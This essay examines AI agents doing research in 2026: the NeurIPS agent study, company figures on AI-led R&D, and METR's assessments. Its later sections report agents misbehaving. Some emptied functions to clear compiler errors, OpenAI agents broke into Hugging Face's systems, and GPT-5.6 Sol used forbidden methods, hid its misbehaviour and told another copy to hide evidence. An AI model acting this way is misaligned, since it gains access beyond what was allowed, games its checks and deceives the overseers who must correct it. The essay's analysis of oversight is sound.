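Much of the work people do has no equivalent of Bun's tests. In research, someone has to decide what evidence would answer a question, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether the result is worth reporting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

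Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, further credit for experiments, and web access. The team used Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. The agents did all the programming and ran all the experiments without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
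| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like those the authors had used. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and presented the negative results as findings. Experiments this small could easily have missed a real effect. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major change of direction afterwards.

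Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended accepting a paper in dozens of rounds. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the researchers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be. Both agents stopped with more than half of their Claude budget unspent and hours still available.

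Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. But blind review has its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that succeed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model or harness is unlikely to explain them.

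The study did not compare the agents with humans. A capable newcomer might also fail to produce a publishable paper in six days, since the original authors had taken months. But a newcomer would be less likely to stop early with a paper that every reviewer had rejected. Elsewhere, agents have beaten experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. The agents in this study could do the same kind of engineering, but they had no score to show which experiments were worth running.

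### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their own research their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" at AL4, when it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At AL3 it can do large parts of a task, but only under close direction.

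More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5, the level at which a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more direct about how much help agents need. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its researchers' agents performed on tasks of different lengths. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from a brief correction to a rescue. Agents therefore seem to have completed a fair number of these tasks without any intervention.

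Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic report from October 2026, which found that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Someone running ten agents will keep most of them waiting, so this doesn't necessarily mean the agents were stuck. Supervision was becoming a larger part of the job, as setting up, directing and checking AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. The report also found that engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the report cautioned that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code.

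All of these figures come from companies that sell the systems they are rating. A company might want to look advanced to investors or cautious to regulators, so it isn't obvious which way any bias would go. Staff opinions are particularly unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about risk.

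A later METR study of Anthropic drew on more evidence, including internal data and access to staff between August and late October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR thought Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI used in research. In informal polls, some employees had said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because faster coding doesn't speed up model development much if experiments still take a week to run.

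METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Progress didn't yet depend on work the models did on their own, although METR saw signs that this could soon change. Its estimate of the pace of progress is very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate also relies on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine the best evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published report to protect confidential information.

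### Who chooses the goal?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how an employee's assignments change with experience. A beginner might be asked to fix a broken export button. Someone more experienced gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down when it is busy, and works out how to reach it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Agents now do much of the beginner and intermediate work, but there is far less evidence that they can do the senior work.

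In August 2026, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's research agents produced. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI's current agents have few opportunities to choose their own goals, so it is hard to say how well they would choose.

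Every agent with a broad assignment chooses smaller goals, as the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did when they abandoned their most ambitious aims. They chose badly, but nobody told them to make that choice. Some of Sumner's agents also made removing compiler errors a goal in itself, and emptied the functions that caused the errors instead of repairing them. Whether this counts as choosing a goal depends on how much weight we give the original request. An office manager whose employer tells her to keep the business running also works towards an aim that somebody else set, but we would still say she has goals of her own.

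### Acting outside the rules

In 2026 agents also did things that nobody had authorised. The best-known case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the break-in. Anthropic has a monitor that screens its agents' actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless.

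An agent can break a rule because it has misunderstood what someone wants. Sumner's agents followed the words of a request but missed its purpose, and they stopped once he explained what he meant, as one would expect after a misunderstanding. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the model used methods that its tasks had ruled out. METR also noted that it concealed misbehaviour. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence.

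But concealment alone doesn't show that the model had adopted a goal of its own. Most of the cheating METR describes helped the model score better on its assigned task. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so it may sometimes reward a model for exploiting a badly designed test. The model could then learn to pursue the score even when the user wants something else. The model didn't choose that goal after weighing alternatives, but people don't choose most of their basic desires either, so a goal that comes from training could still be the model's own.

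An agent would give stronger evidence of acting on its own if it pursued the same unauthorised aim across many unrelated tasks, accepted a lower score to achieve it and continued after clear instructions to stop. Breaking into a system to do better in a test doesn't meet that standard, however serious the damage. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at hiding them.

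Why an agent broke into a computer system makes little difference to the system's owner, but it matters more to whoever has to prevent another break-in. Clearer instructions may be enough to correct a misunderstanding, but they are less likely to help if the model has learned to prioritize its score over the instructions. Developers would then need to change the training or restrict what the agent can access.

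### What an agent keeps from its work

Current agents largely fail to meet Sutton's demand that a system learn from the results of its own actions. Their weights stay frozen, so from one session to the next they keep only what the harness has saved.

The saved guide that Claude wrote for the Bun project let dozens of agents follow decisions they hadn't been part of, and when Sumner corrected an instruction, the change applied to all of them at once. But Sumner noticed most of the problems and decided what the agents should learn from them. For example, he came up with the rule about workarounds after watching the agents fail.

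The NeurIPS experiment gave the agents more responsibility for learning from their mistakes, and they did poorly. Over a week they received plenty of feedback, all of which they could read, but they continued with the same weak experiments and gradually stopped following their original instructions. Their frozen weights may not have been the main problem, since a person who had read dozens of rejections would quickly see that something had to change. Letting the agents update their weights might therefore not have improved their papers.

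A company can also use its agents' work to train or design its next model. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that this process is already significant. But people still decide what to put into the next model, and any improvement has to wait until they have built it.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

The *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio criticised, published in February 2026, treated the models' wide-ranging performance as proof that general intelligence has already arrived. The papers in the NeurIPS experiment illustrate why he distrusts outward signs of intelligence. They had hypotheses, experiments and conclusions, so a hurried reader might have mistaken them for competent research, but the original authors could see that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

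But this emerged from a closer examination of performance. If the agents had answered the questions correctly and defended their methods against people who had studied them for months, the papers would have been much harder to dismiss as imitation.

A different weakness of the *Nature* argument is that a system can perform well across many fields and still be very uneven. METR's results suggest that the same model may manage a day's work of one kind and only minutes of another. People are uneven too, so this doesn't show that models lack general intelligence, but an employer can't assume that an agent that succeeds in one job will cope with the next. A system that could answer any question might also meet the commentary's standard for general intelligence without being able to run a small shop for a month.
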